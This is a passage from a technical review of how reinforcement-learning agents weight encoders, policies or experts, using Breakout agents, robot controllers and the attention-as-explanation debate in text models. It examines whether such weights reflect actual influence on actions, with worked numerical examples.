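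One remedy is a permutation test like the one in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, which compares a neural signal with behaviour recorded in other sessions. For Breakout, an analyst would pair each game's weights with the brick counts of other games. These mismatched pairs will also correlate, because every game starts with a full wall and loses bricks. A game's weights would therefore have to match its own brick count clearly better than they match the others.

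An experimenter can avoid the problem by choosing the situations independently of one another. *ToyBox* (2018) presents a version of Breakout that makes this possible, and Atrey and colleagues used the same software to move the bricks. One of its tests gives the agent a board with a tunnel complete except for one brick, to see whether the agent can aim at that brick. The agents hit the ball to predictable places whatever the board. For a WSA agent, an experimenter could show the same sparse wall with the ball above and below it, then put the bricks back without moving the ball. Changing only the displayed score would also be useful, because Zahavy and colleagues found that their agent's value estimates responded to the score digits. Some combinations, such as a ball above an unbroken wall, would be unlike the encoders' training data, which could itself shift the weights, so it is safer to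 use boards that also occur in normal play.

Even a hundred games from one agent can't show whether another agent, trained the same way from different starting parameters, would weight its encoders similarly. To test this, an analyst would calculate one figure for each of several agents, such as the difference in segmentation weight between frames with the ball above the wall and frames with it below, at similar brick counts, and report how much that figure varies between agents. If all the agents share one set of frozen encoders, the pattern could still depend on those particular encoders, so some agents would need newly pre-trained ones.

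## Do other agents shift their weights between parts in the same way?

The Breakout plot shows one agent in one game. Other researchers have built agents that weight several parts, and some have recorded the weights during a task. In most of these agents, the parts are complete policies, simple controllers or different sensors rather than encoders. Their weights can usually shift when the situation changes. The evidence that they do ranges from a few sample frames to curves over a whole run, and in several agents the design already guarantees part of the pattern.

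### Weighting whole policies

An agent that already has policies for related tasks can mix the actions they recommend instead of mixing representations. *Attend, Adapt and Transfer* (Rajendran et al., 2017) describes an early agent of this kind. Its attention network uses the current state to weight each policy, including a new one that learns from scratch, so the weights can change at every step. The agent draws its action from the weighted mixture. The older policies are frozen.

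In one demonstration, Rajendran and colleagues used two Pong experts, each good at playing the ball in a different part of the screen. In their sample frames, the larger weight shifts from one expert to the other as the ball moves between the lower and upper parts. A few frames are weak evidence, but the researchers knew beforehand what each expert was good at, so the frames do test a prediction.

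*Flexible Attention-Based Multi-Policy Fusion for Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chiu, Tuan and colleagues, 2022) introduces a more flexible agent called KIAN. It combines a learned policy with frozen ones, which are short hand-written rules such as moving towards a door if one is in view. None of these rules can finish the task alone. KIAN weights the policies by dot-product attention with softmax, comparing a list of numbers computed from the current state with a short learned list stored for each policy.

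In KIAN, a policy's stored list is the same in every state, so its score doesn't depend on the action it currently recommends. WSA computes each score from the encoder's current embedding. If an encoder's output became unusual, WSA could adjust that encoder's score directly, whereas KIAN would need to have learned that a policy recommends poor actions in that kind of state.

The weights also have a different meaning when KIAN controls a robot arm. At each step, it picks one policy at random, using the weights as probabilities, and follows that policy instead of blending the policies' recommended movements. A policy with a weight of 0.4 therefore has a 40 per cent chance of being chosen, and the policy chosen may have a low weight.

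Chiu and colleagues found that a policy can gain weight for a reason unrelated to how good its actions are. Many learning algorithms add a bonus for the entropy of the action probabilities, which is higher when the agent's choices are more varied. Suppose there are four actions, and one policy gives each a probability of 0.25 while another always moves right. Mixing the two with equal weights gives an entropy of 1.55 bits, and raising the random policy's weight to 0.9 increases it to 1.98 bits. If both policies led to the same reward, the bonus alone would shift weight towards the random one.

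If training maximises the mixture's entropy and one policy is far closer to random than the others, that policy's weight provably approaches 1. On two robot-arm tasks, pushing an object and picking one up, KIAN without a correction for this problem did worse than an agent that learned without any rules. The correction changes how the rule-based policies enter the mixture, so that being less random no longer puts them at a disadvantage.

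WSA's Atari training also includes a small bonus of this kind. The proof does not apply directly, because WSA mixes embeddings rather than action probabilities, but an encoder whose embedding makes the agent's choices more varied could still gain some weight from the bonus. Training a second agent without the bonus would show whether the effect is large enough to matter. The timing in the Breakout plot cannot be compared with KIAN, because Chiu and colleagues report learning curves and success rates, not weights over an episode.

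Arora (2025), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Language-Encoded Gated Policy Networks*, shows an agent called LEXPOL switching from one policy to another. The agent moves around a T-shaped space with a red goal at the right end and a blue goal at the left, and it has one frozen policy for reaching each goal. Arora sets a new task, "go to the red goal, then the blue goal", and trains only the gate (the small network that weights the policies) and the layers that process the instruction. The agent earns a reward at each goal and a penalty for the wrong order or for taking too long. A map of the space shows which policy dominates at each state, with darker colours where it dominates more strongly.

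The map is hard to reconcile with the design. Arora describes a gate whose only input is an encoding of the written instruction. The instruction doesn't change during an episode, so the weights shouldn't either. An agent using a fixed blend of "go right" and "go left" would not visit the two goals in turn.

The gate could not weight the policies correctly from the agent's position alone. An agent that starts in the stem of the T goes along the right arm to reach red, then back along it to reach blue. At the same spot, it needs the red policy on the way out and the blue policy on the way back. The gate must therefore have had some record of whether the agent had reached red, unless the instruction changed midway or the map shows something other than the gate's output. An agent that solved the task must have changed direction, but the published description does not explain how the weights could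 have produced that change.

LEXPOL's closest relative, a 2021 method called CARE, weights encoders as WSA does. According to Arora, CARE sets the weights from a description of the task, so they can differ between opening a door and closing a window but would stay constant during an episode. An agent can therefore weight several encoders without shifting between them as it acts.

### Experts simple enough to inspect

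Walking is a useful case because the movement repeats. In *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020) trained simulated robots whose policy consists of a small number of experts, as few as ten. Each expert pairs an action with a state the robot passed through during training. The closer the robot's current state is to an expert's stored state, the more weight that expert's action receives. The experts and the rule for weighting them change together during training, but both are fixed by the time the researchers record a walk.

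In a one-legged hopping robot, one expert switches on briefly as the leg pushes off. Another then rotates the ankle so that the foot is parallel to the floor. A third, which handles the landing, stays on the longest because the robot spends most of its time in the air. The sequence repeats with every hop. In a two-legged runner, four experts take turns. Two push off, one leg after the other, and two extend the legs for landing in the opposite order.

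The repetition is weak evidence on its own. The weights depend only on the robot's state, and a steady walk keeps returning to similar states, so the weights have to repeat even if the experts are not meaningful. Akrour and colleagues got better evidence by testing the experts one at a time. They put the robot into an expert's stored state and ran that expert's action for five time steps. The resulting movements matched the phases of the walk in which the experts were active.

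The researchers also trained a version in which the learning algorithm could adjust the stored states freely. In every environment, one of the two standard algorithms they tried scored higher this way than their own method. But some of the stored states became unnatural poses in which parts of the robot collided with each other, and the researchers could not relate the individual experts to the overall movement. The weights were just as easy to plot as before, but the parts being weighted no longer had a clear meaning. The same risk exists with WSA, because its adapters can change what an embedding contains.

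The formula for the weights has another useful feature. If aᵢ is expert i's raw activation, which combines its closeness to the current state with a learned importance, its weight is

wᵢ = aᵢ / (a₁ + a₂ + … + 1)

The extra 1 in the divisor represents a default action of zero. When the robot is far from every stored state, all the raw activations are tiny, so the default action gets nearly all the weight. An example with two experts shows how this differs from using weights that must sum to one.

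| Situation | Raw activations | Weights with a default | Default's share | Weights that must sum to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 3 and 1 | 0.60 and 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.03 and 0.01 | 0.03 and 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.75 and 0.25 |

WSA has no such default, so a general fall in its raw scores would not show in the plotted weights. Recording the raw scores as well would reveal it.

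The robots had ten experts, but the hopper's movement relied on only three and the runner's on four. When Akrour and colleagues trained robots with so few experts from the start, the robots never learned to walk and at best stayed upright. The other experts may have helped the robots learn, even though the finished walk hardly used them. A larger set may also have given the algorithm more chances to find a few good experts.

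In *SMoSE*, Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2024) built an even simpler agent, in which only one of eight experts acts at each step. Each expert is a linear formula that turns the robot's state into an action. A linear router, another small selecting network, scores the experts and activates the highest-scoring one. The router and the experts learn together from reward. The active expert can change at every step, but Vincze and colleagues explain the agent mainly from its coefficients rather than from a plot of an episode.

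Their main example is a two-jointed arm that has to bring its fingertip to a target. Let y be the target's vertical position and d the fingertip's vertical position minus the target's. Four of the experts have approximately these scores:

| Expert | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7y − 5.6d |
| 2 | −3.5y + 8.3d |
| 7 | −2.5y + 6.4d |
| 8 | −2.6y + 10.3d |

Vincze and colleagues describe expert 7 as the one for targets on the negative side with the fingertip well above them, and infer from the coefficients that expert 8 acts much more often. That description is sensible, but the published numbers imply that expert 7 never acts. It outscores expert 8 only if 0.1y is greater than 3.9d, expert 2 only if y is greater than 1.9d, and expert 1 only if 12d is greater than 5.2y. No values of y and d meet all three conditions. The published scores leave out small terms that might give expert 7 an occasional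 step, and a record of which expert acts during some test episodes would show whether they do.

How often each expert acts also depends on more than the reward. Routers of this kind tend to underuse some experts, so Vincze and colleagues added a penalty for uneven use during training. An expert may therefore act more often than its usefulness alone would justify. WSA's published objective has no such penalty, so its weights aren't affected in this way.

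### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Some robots give different weights to their senses. *See, Hear, and Feel* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that uses attention to combine a camera, a contact microphone and a touch sensor when pouring and when packing objects tightly. Sound can reveal an event that the camera can't see, and touch gives fine detail once there is contact, so the senses are useful at different moments. *Play to the Score* (Feng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a later robot, MS-Bot, that changes the priority of its senses with the stage of the task. MS-Bot's training divides the task into stages, so its designers partly built in any shift between them. The WSA agent receives no information about stages, so a shift in its weights would have to come from the frames and the reward.

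Both robots learn by imitating a demonstrator, without any reward. They have no value estimate, so a sense cannot gain weight by helping to predict future reward, which rules out one possible explanation for its weight. The demonstrations also stay the same throughout training, unlike the screens a Breakout agent sees, so any rise in a sense's average weight on them must come from a change in the network.

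*Factor-Aware Mixture-of-Experts with Pretrained Encoder for Combinatorial Generalization* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent robot system that is closer to WSA's structure. It trains five adapters on one frozen image encoder. Each adapter learns from demonstrations that vary one factor: object size, colour, lighting, friction or camera position. The adapters are then frozen, and a gate that weights their outputs is trained along with a new policy. The gate computes its weights from the current image features, so they can change from frame to frame. Over nine simulated tasks that varied one to five of these factors, the robot succeeded in 54 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 20 per cent for the best of the other methods.

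The success rate doesn't show that the gate picks the adapter that matches the conditions, but this is easy to test because each adapter has a known speciality. If only the lighting changes, the lighting adapter's weight should rise. If the new lighting lasts the whole episode, the weight should stay high too, and a shift halfway through would suggest that the gate was responding to something else, such as the position of the arm. Friction is barely visible in a single image, so the friction adapter's weight probably depends on some visible feature that correlated with friction in the training data, or on how objects have moved.

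### Routing image patches, and router collapse

*VER* divides each image into patches and routes each patch separately. Its network has 12 layers, and each of the last three contains six experts. For every patch, the router in each of these layers picks two experts and sums their outputs, weighted by its probabilities. The experts are first trained by distillation to reproduce the outputs of three large image models. They are then frozen, and the router and a new policy learn from demonstrations.

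During distillation, each of the three image models had its own router, which could draw on any of the six experts, so a high weight for expert 3 doesn't mean that the robot is using a particular source model. In a version that is easier to read, the robot chooses one source model's router for each frame. When a robot hand had to turn a pen, this version succeeded in 81.2 per cent of attempts, about the same as the best patch-by-patch version (80.8 per cent). When the hand had to move a ball to a target, it succeeded in 41.2 per cent, against 56.4. The weights that are easiest to understand may therefore belong to a weaker agent.

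*VER* reports how often the robot uses each expert over the course of training and across whole datasets. It doesn't report how this changes during an episode, so it provides little evidence about when the weights shift. It does explain how an expert can end up with a low weight by accident.

Training adjusts each expert's score using the gradient of the loss, which is the error that training tries to reduce. For expert i the gradient is

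∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ(mᵢqᵢ − q)

Here zᵢ is the score, pᵢ is the probability the router gives the expert, and mᵢ is 1 if the expert is chosen and 0 otherwise. The term qᵢ measures how the loss responds to the expert's output, and q measures the same for the current mixture. Training moves the score against the gradient.

For a chosen expert, the formula compares its output with the mixture, much as the WSA gradient does. For any other expert, mᵢ is zero, so qᵢ drops out. The score still changes, but the change does not depend on what that expert could have contributed.

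Suppose three experts each output a single number, and the loss falls by one for every unit the combined output rises. Expert C has the highest output and would lower the loss most, but the router initially gives it the lowest probability.

| Expert | Output | Probability | Push on score, top two active | Push on score, all active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.55 |
| B | 2 | 0.3 | +0.27 | −0.03 |
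| C | 5 | 0.2 | −0.22 | +0.58 |

When only the top two are active, training pushes C's score down whatever C outputs, and the router increasingly favors a choice that has never been compared with the best alternative. When all three are active, C's score gets the strongest upward push.

The risk of router collapse is greatest at the start of training. The router is small and learns quickly, while the policy that uses its output is large and starts with random parameters. Early on, the differences between experts are mostly noise, because the policy cannot yet make good use of any of them. If the router settles on two experts before the policy has learned much, the other four get no useful signal, and the choice may persist even after the policy could benefit from them.

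The researchers trained ten robots per task from different random starting points. In the pen task, two of the ten settled on a fixed pattern of expert use after 10 passes through the data, although training normally ran for 200. In the ball task, three robots settled after about 20 passes. The final patterns also differed widely between robots, as one would expect if chance early in training had decided them.

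To prevent this, the researchers start with all six experts active and gradually reduce the number to two. The ten robots then used the experts in more similar ways. Average success in the ball task rose from 47.6 to 56.4 per cent. In the pen task it rose only from 78.0 to 80.8 per cent, a small gain compared with the variation between robots. So in the pen task, robots that had settled on quite different experts performed nearly as well on average as robots that had explored more widely, even though one robot could ignore an expert that was important to another.

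### What a low weight can mean

Unlike *VER*, whose cut-off causes collapse, WSA includes every embedding in the sum at every step, so the gradient for an encoder's score always includes that encoder's own embedding. WSA also does not multiply the score's gradient by the encoder's current weight. A softmax gate does, so a part with a weight of 0.01 receives a gradient only a fiftieth as large as a part with a weight of 0.5, if the two differ equally from the mixture. In this respect, WSA gives a neglected encoder a better chance of recovery than most of the agents above.

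But an encoder with a low weight may still miss this chance. The low weight also slows the training of its adapter, so its embedding may still be poor by the time the policy can use the information, and a low weight would then still be appropriate. If the scoring network's last step replaces negative scores with zero, an encoder could also be excluded in a second way. An encoder that scored zero on a frame would get no gradient of its own there, and its score could recover only if training on other encoders or frames changed the shared network.

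A low weight for the keypoint encoder in Breakout could therefore mean that its information is useless, that other encoders already supply it, or that its adapter was never trained properly. The plotted curve would look the same in all three cases. If agents trained from different starting points gave the keypoint encoder very different weights but played equally well, the low weight would reflect the training run more than the game.

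A more direct test would use a gradual start like the one in *VER*. An experimenter could fix all four weights at 0.25 for the first million steps, so that every adapter learns at a comparable rate, and then let the scoring network set them. If the keypoint encoder's weight still fell to near zero, a bad start would be an unlikely explanation. If the weight stayed high and the agent scored more points, the original agent had probably been neglecting a useful encoder.

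Removing the encoder from the original agent could not show whether an agent that started differently would depend on it. The original agent had learned to play without the encoder, so its score might hardly change even if the other agent would have needed it to find the ball.

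## Does a larger weight mean a larger contribution to the action?

Piccoli and colleagues write that the weights show which encoders are "most influential in a given context". This assumes that a larger weight means a larger effect on the agent's actions, but simple arithmetic shows that this isn't necessarily true.

Suppose an agent has two encoders, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 10) and weights 0.8 and 0.2. The combined representation is (0.8, 2.0). If an action's score is the sum of these two numbers, the first encoder contributes 0.8 and the second contributes 2.0, or about 70 per cent of the score, despite its smaller weight.

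### Weight, length and direction

A simple policy scores an action by multiplying each number in the combined representation by a coefficient and adding up the results. If p is the list of coefficients for one action, the contribution of encoder i to that action's score is

cᵢ = wᵢ(p·Eᵢ) = wᵢ × |Eᵢ| × |p| × cos θᵢ

Here |Eᵢ| is the length of the embedding (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) and θᵢ is the angle between the embedding and p. The length of p is the same for every encoder, so contributions differ because of the weight, the embedding's length and the angle. A plot of weights shows only the weight. The formula is exact for a policy with no hidden layers and approximate for a deeper one.

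The attention mechanism in transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also multiplies vectors by weights and adds them up. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring the length of each vector after the multiplication instead of looking at the weight alone. For WSA this length would be |wᵢEᵢ|, which is 0.8 for the first encoder in the example and 2.0 for the second.

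The correction made a large difference in BERT, a language model that reads text with special markers between passages. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT puts a lot of attention weight on these separators, yet changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through the model and found that the separators' vectors tend to be short where their weights are large (a rank correlation of −0.69). The weighted vectors were therefore small, so the separators contributed little. For ordinary words, the correlation was close to zero (−0.06).

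They also used weights and weighted lengths to work out which German word a translation system was using for each English one. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 per cent with weights and 25.0 per cent with weighted lengths.

In BERT, the typical spread of vector lengths was only about 22 per cent of the average. The spread could be much larger in WSA, because the four encoders come from three separately trained models, each encoder has its own adapter, and Piccoli and colleagues describe no step that equalises the embeddings' lengths. Anyone with the trained agent could calculate the weighted lengths from a recorded game.

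But a long vector can contribute nothing. If the action's score in the example were just the first number in the combined representation, the second encoder would contribute zero, although its weighted embedding would have a length of 2.0.

In Breakout, which has only four actions, a vector's length could be a poor guide to its effect on the agent's choice. The policy turns four scores into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores count. With a simple policy, those differences depend on at most three directions in a 256-dimensional space. A vector pointing in a random direction would have, on average, about 1 per cent of its squared length in the part of the space that affects the choice. Vectors from trained adapters should have a much larger share there, but how much larger has to be measured separately,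 because it can't be worked out from their lengths.

Length was a poor guide in one of Kobayashi and colleagues' own results. When they tried to match each English word the system was about to produce to its German source word, the layer with the longest weighted vectors had an error rate of 83.0 per cent, compared with 41.4 per cent for the best layer.

### Adapters can trade size against weight

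The adapters learn along with the scoring network, so an encoder can gain influence through a larger weight or a larger embedding. In the example, the adapters could multiply the first embedding by 4 and the second by 0.25 while the scoring network swaps the weights.

| | First encoder | Second encoder | Combined representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | (1, 0) | (0, 10) | |
| Original weights | 0.8 | 0.2 | (0.8, 2.0) |
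| Rescaled embeddings | (4, 0) | (0, 2.5) | |
| New weights | 0.2 | 0.8 | (0.8, 2.0) |

The policy receives the same input and takes the same action, but the plot now shows the second encoder with the largest weight. On a single frame, any positive weights vᵢ that sum to one can replace the weights wᵢ without changing the policy's input, as long as each embedding is multiplied by wᵢ/vᵢ.

Over a whole game the exchange is harder, because an adapter's parameters are fixed once training ends. Suppose adapter i makes its embedding kᵢ times as long on every frame. This is possible if its non-linearity just replaces negative numbers with zero, since multiplying all the adapter's parameters by kᵢ then multiplies its output by exactly kᵢ. (Piccoli and colleagues don't name the non-linearity, and one that flattens out for large inputs would allow only a rough version.) Suppose also that each raw score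 falls by the same factor. After the division that makes the weights sum to one, the new combined representation is

R′ = R / (w₁/k₁ + w₂/k₂ + w₃/k₃ + w₄/k₄)

The encoders contribute in the same proportions as before, but the total changes by a factor that depends on the original weights. With the two encoders above, the divisor is 1 on the frame in the table, so the exchange is exact there. On a frame where the original weights were 0.5 and 0.5, the divisor is 2.125, so R′ is less than half as long as R. A simple policy without constant terms would still rank the actions in the same order, but with smaller gaps between their scores. If the original weights never changed, the divisor would be constant, and the policy's coefficients could be rescaled to cancel it, making the compensation exact for the whole game.

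The shared scoring network makes an exact exchange even less likely, because its input is each embedding after the adapter has resized it. Making an embedding four times as long changes that input, but the raw score need not fall to a quarter. If all the embeddings grew by the same factor, smaller input parameters in the scoring network could cancel the change, but then the weights would stay the same too. If the factors differed, the network would have to infer the encoder from the embedding and adjust the score to match. A flexible network could learn to do this approximately for the frames that occur during play.

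Two WSA agents could therefore play almost identically but have quite different weight plots. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure largely solves this problem. The weighted lengths would be much more similar, because the exchange barely changes the product of weight and embedding.

### Different weights for the same action

When embeddings overlap, different weights can give the same result even if the adapters stay the same. For example, if three encoders have embeddings (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), the third is the average of the other two, so the agent can move equal amounts of weight from the first two to the third without changing the result.

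| Weights | Combined representation |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (1, 1) |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | (1, 1) |
| 0, 0, 1 | (1, 1) |

In general, changing the weights by amounts dᵢ leaves the combined representation the same if the changes sum to zero and d₁E₁ + d₂E₂ + d₃E₃ + … = 0. Weighted lengths don't resolve this ambiguity. The third encoder's weighted length is 0 in the first row and 1.41 in the last, but the agent behaves the same way in both.

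Four embeddings of 256 numbers each will almost never satisfy this condition exactly. But different combined representations can still lead to the same action, because the top-ranked action depends only on which score is highest. Suppose each of the four embeddings, used alone, would give "move right" the highest score. With a simple policy, the lead of "move right" over any other action is the weighted average of its leads under the four embeddings. Those leads are all positive, so their average is positive too, and "move right" ranks first whatever the weights are, provided none is negative.

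On frames where all the embeddings favour the same action, the weights can affect how strongly the agent prefers that action but not which action it prefers. A plot of weights would be easier to interpret if it marked these frames. An analyst can find them by giving the policy each embedding alone and recording the preferred action. This test is less reliable for deeper policies, which may respond oddly to a single embedding.

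Training may often make the adapters' outputs agree, because the reward pushes them in the same direction on a given frame and several of the encoders can supply the ball's position. Only experiments that remove or disturb the encoders can measure how much they duplicate each other. Researchers have also searched for alternative attention weights that leave a text model's prediction unchanged, and they disagree about what such weights prove.

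### Contributions that cancel

Encoders that favour different actions can cancel each other out. Suppose the agent prefers "right" to "left" when the first number in the combined representation is larger than the second.

| Encoder | Weight | Embedding | Weighted length | Contribution to the lead of "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeyNet | 0.4 | (5, 0) | 2.0 | +2.0 |
| Video object segmentation | 0.4 | (0, 5) | 2.0 | −2.0 |
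| State representation | 0.2 | (1, 0) | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | | +0.2 |

The two encoders with most of the weight also have the longest weighted embeddings, but their contributions to the choice cancel out. The agent moves right because of the state representation. Neither encoder is irrelevant, since each would influence the choice if the other were missing.

If the adapters replace negative numbers with zero and no weight is negative, every number added to form the combined representation is zero or more, so nothing can cancel at that stage. This is the case in the table, where the combined representation is (2.2, 2.0). The cancellation happens afterwards, when the policy compares the two actions, so an analyst who looked only at the combined representation would see two large inputs but not the conflict.

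Cancellation also makes percentages misleading. KeyNet's contribution is 1,000 per cent of the total. Explanations therefore need to give contributions as signed amounts, which a bar chart whose segments add up to 100 per cent can't show.

### The influence of the context

The autoencoder that supplies the context can have a large influence, but Piccoli and colleagues' plot has no curve for it because it acts only through the weights of the other encoders.

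If a different context changes the weights on the earlier embeddings, (1, 0) and (0, 10), from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8, the action's score rises from 2.8 to 8.2. The second encoder's contribution rises from 2.0 to 8.0, but its embedding stays the same, and the autoencoder causes the whole change. In a table of contributions, this rise could look like evidence that the second encoder detected something.

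With the embeddings held fixed, the change in an action's score is

Δscore = Δw₁(p·E₁) + Δw₂(p·E₂) + …

The context changes the weights by amounts that sum to zero, so it has no effect on an action's score if every embedding alone would give the action the same score. It has a larger effect when those scores are further apart. Here the two embeddings alone would give scores of 1 and 10, so moving 0.6 of the weight from the first to the second adds 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 to the score.

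The segmentation encoder's rising weight in Breakout could come from a change in the context while the segmentation embedding stayed much the same. An experimenter could test this by combining the embeddings from a late frame with the context from an early one and recalculating the weights. The context would be responsible if the segmentation weight fell to its early level, and the embeddings would be responsible if it stayed high. Frames with the ball and paddle in similar places would be the best pairs, because a context that doesn't match the embeddings at all could produce weights that never occur in play.

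Each embedding influences the action in two ways. For example, the segmentation embedding adds to the combined representation, and it also helps set its own raw score, which changes all four weights after the division. The contribution wᵢ(p·Eᵢ) is calculated with the weights held fixed, so it leaves out the embedding's effect on the weights.

### Choosing an action and predicting reward

An encoder can get a larger weight just by improving the value estimate, but only if the value estimate and the policy both use the combined representation.

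The policy and the value estimate very likely share the representation in the PPO agents, though Piccoli and colleagues never state this outright. The researchers built these agents on two public code libraries and, in the main comparison, changed only the architecture. They describe the network after the combination module as one that maps the representation "to actions (or values)". In one of the libraries, Stable-Baselines3, PPO agents by default use the same feature extractor for the policy and the value estimate, according to the documentation page *Policy Networks*. In WSA, that part contains the adapters and the scoring network. The documentation of the other library, CleanRL, also lists a shared network among the features of its Atari version. Checking the released WSA code would settle the question.

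*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) explains that in the standard Atari version, two small output layers, one for the action scores and one for the value, take the same features as input. In WSA, the scoring network would therefore learn from both layers at once, and the resulting weight would not show how much each layer contributed to it.

Suppose the first example is changed so that the policy uses only the first number in the combined representation (0.8, 2.0) and the value estimate uses only the second. The second encoder then contributes 2.0 to the value estimate but nothing to the action's score, to which the first encoder contributes 0.8. If the second encoder's weight rises late in the game, the agent may simply be predicting its future score more accurately.

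In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured how much the information needed for the two tasks differs. They trained PPO agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games, with either one shared network or separate networks for the policy and the value estimate. The table shows how much more or less information each separate network carried than the shared one.

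| Information about | Policy network | Value network |
|---|---|---|
| The action taken between two consecutive frames | +23% | −48% |
| The value of the situation | +37% | +41% |
| Whether two frames are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The networks clearly specialise, and Garcin and colleagues argue that a shared representation will generally not be the best one for both tasks. The agents with separate networks also played better than agents with a shared network four times as large. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if the value loss dominates training, the shared features may become good for predicting reward but poor for improving the policy.

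The percentages probably don't apply to WSA, because these agents trained their own encoders and WSA can only adapt and mix frozen ones. But the adapters and the scoring network are subject to the same conflict, so the value estimate remains a possible cause of the segmentation weight's late rise in Breakout.

Switching off the sharing would be a good test, because the agent would then have one set of adapters and weights for the policy and another for the value estimate, both using the same frozen encoders. If the segmentation weight rose late in the game only in the value estimate's set, the rise would have little to do with moving the paddle. The value estimate would still influence the policy, though, because PPO uses it to judge which actions were better than expected. Garcin and colleagues found that a separate value network still affected which situations the policy visited, and they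 attribute most of the extra value information in the policy network to this effect.

The DQN agents have no separate policy. They predict the future reward for each action and usually take the action with the highest prediction. An encoder that raises all the predictions equally could make them more accurate without changing which action is chosen, so a high weight doesn't necessarily mean a large contribution to the action in these agents either.

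### Making the weights easier to compare

One remedy is to rescale every embedding to a length of 1 before applying the weights. Each encoder's weight would then equal the length of its weighted embedding, and adapters could no longer offset a small weight with a large embedding. In the first example, the embeddings would become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the contributions would be 0.8 and 0.2, matching the weights.

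However, equal lengths don't guarantee equal effects, because the policy can still respond more strongly to some directions than to others. It could restore the old contributions by learning a coefficient of 10 for the second number. Rescaling also discards the information in an embedding's length. A segmentation embedding might be close to zero when nothing is moving, and stretching it to full length would amplify whatever noise remained. The researchers would also have to train a new agent with rescaling, because adding it to a trained agent would change how that agent plays.

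Reporting each encoder's contribution to each action's score is more direct and requires no retraining. The analyst can subtract the encoder's average contribution across all actions, since that part doesn't affect the choice. The encoder's contribution to the value estimate can be listed separately. This accounts for length, direction and cancellation.

With a deeper policy, the contributions depend on how the analyst calculates them. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020), which discusses several methods for text models, distinguishes a model's sensitivity to an input from the input's effect on the prediction. Sensitivity is the gradient, or how fast the output changes as the input changes. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives an estimate of the effect. An embedding near zero on a given frame can have a large gradient and still contribute very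 little to the action.

The gradient can also be zero for an input that matters. Suppose the action's score is the sum of 0.8 and 2.0 as before, but a hidden layer caps it at 1. Small changes in either contribution don't change the score, because the sum is well above the cap. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient as all the inputs grow from zero to their actual values. Another option is to remove one contribution and measure how far the score drops.

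| Method | First encoder | Second encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from zero | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Removing one contribution | 0 | 0.20 |

All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Only integrated gradients divides the whole score of 1 between the encoders, and the split depends on using zero as the starting point. Researchers who publish an encoder's contribution therefore need to state how they calculated it.

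Bastings and Filippova prefer methods like these to attention weights because they usually follow the whole computation from input to prediction, while a weight reflects only one point in it. For WSA, this advantage depends on where the calculation starts. If it starts from the weighted embeddings, it treats the weights as fixed and leaves out the context. Starting from the outputs of all five frozen networks includes their effects on the weights, so the autoencoder is also assigned a contribution.

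Overlap remains a problem for all of these methods. If three encoders produce the embeddings (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and the action score adds the two numbers, the total is 2 however the agent divides the weight. The third encoder's contribution, though, can be anything from 0 to 2. Even when it is 2, the agent might do just as well without that encoder if it could move the weight to the other two.

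## What did the dispute over attention weights in text models establish?

In 2019, language researchers began to dispute whether attention weights explain a model's output. Most of the models they studied were text classifiers, which use a weighted sum of word vectors much as a WSA agent uses a weighted sum of embeddings.

### Checking the weights against other measures

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, meaning that the highly weighted words are responsible for it. If so, the weights should agree with other measures of word importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction.

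Their measures included the gradient with respect to each word, calculated with the attention weights held fixed, and leave-one-out, which deletes a word and records how much the prediction changes. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 if they agree on half the pairs.

Their main models had a recurrent encoder, which reads the whole text in both directions before the model computes attention weights. Each word's vector therefore also carries information about the surrounding words. For comparison, they tested an encoder that processes each word separately.

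| Texts classified as | Weights and gradient, recurrent encoder | Weights and gradient, separate words | Weights and leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film review | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Post about baseball | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Acute anaemia | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

Agreement was much higher when the encoder processed each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspected that recurrent encoders lower agreement by mixing information across words, so that a weight displayed over one word may reflect information from others.

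They also looked for different weights that would give nearly the same prediction. For each text, they shuffled the weights 100 times, then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while moving the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the model output 0.01 both times. Such alternatives were common. In the main exception, hospital records that the model classified as showing diabetes, changing the weights changed the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

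Jain and Wallace conceded that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not definitive measures of importance, and that many irrelevant words could lower τ. They also accepted that a text may have several good explanations, and that a model's attention mechanism might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights. A later objection is that disagreement with one importance measure is weak evidence against attention, because the measures also disagree with each other. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) cites work by Neely and colleagues, who found little correlation among a range of them.

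### Removing the most heavily weighted items

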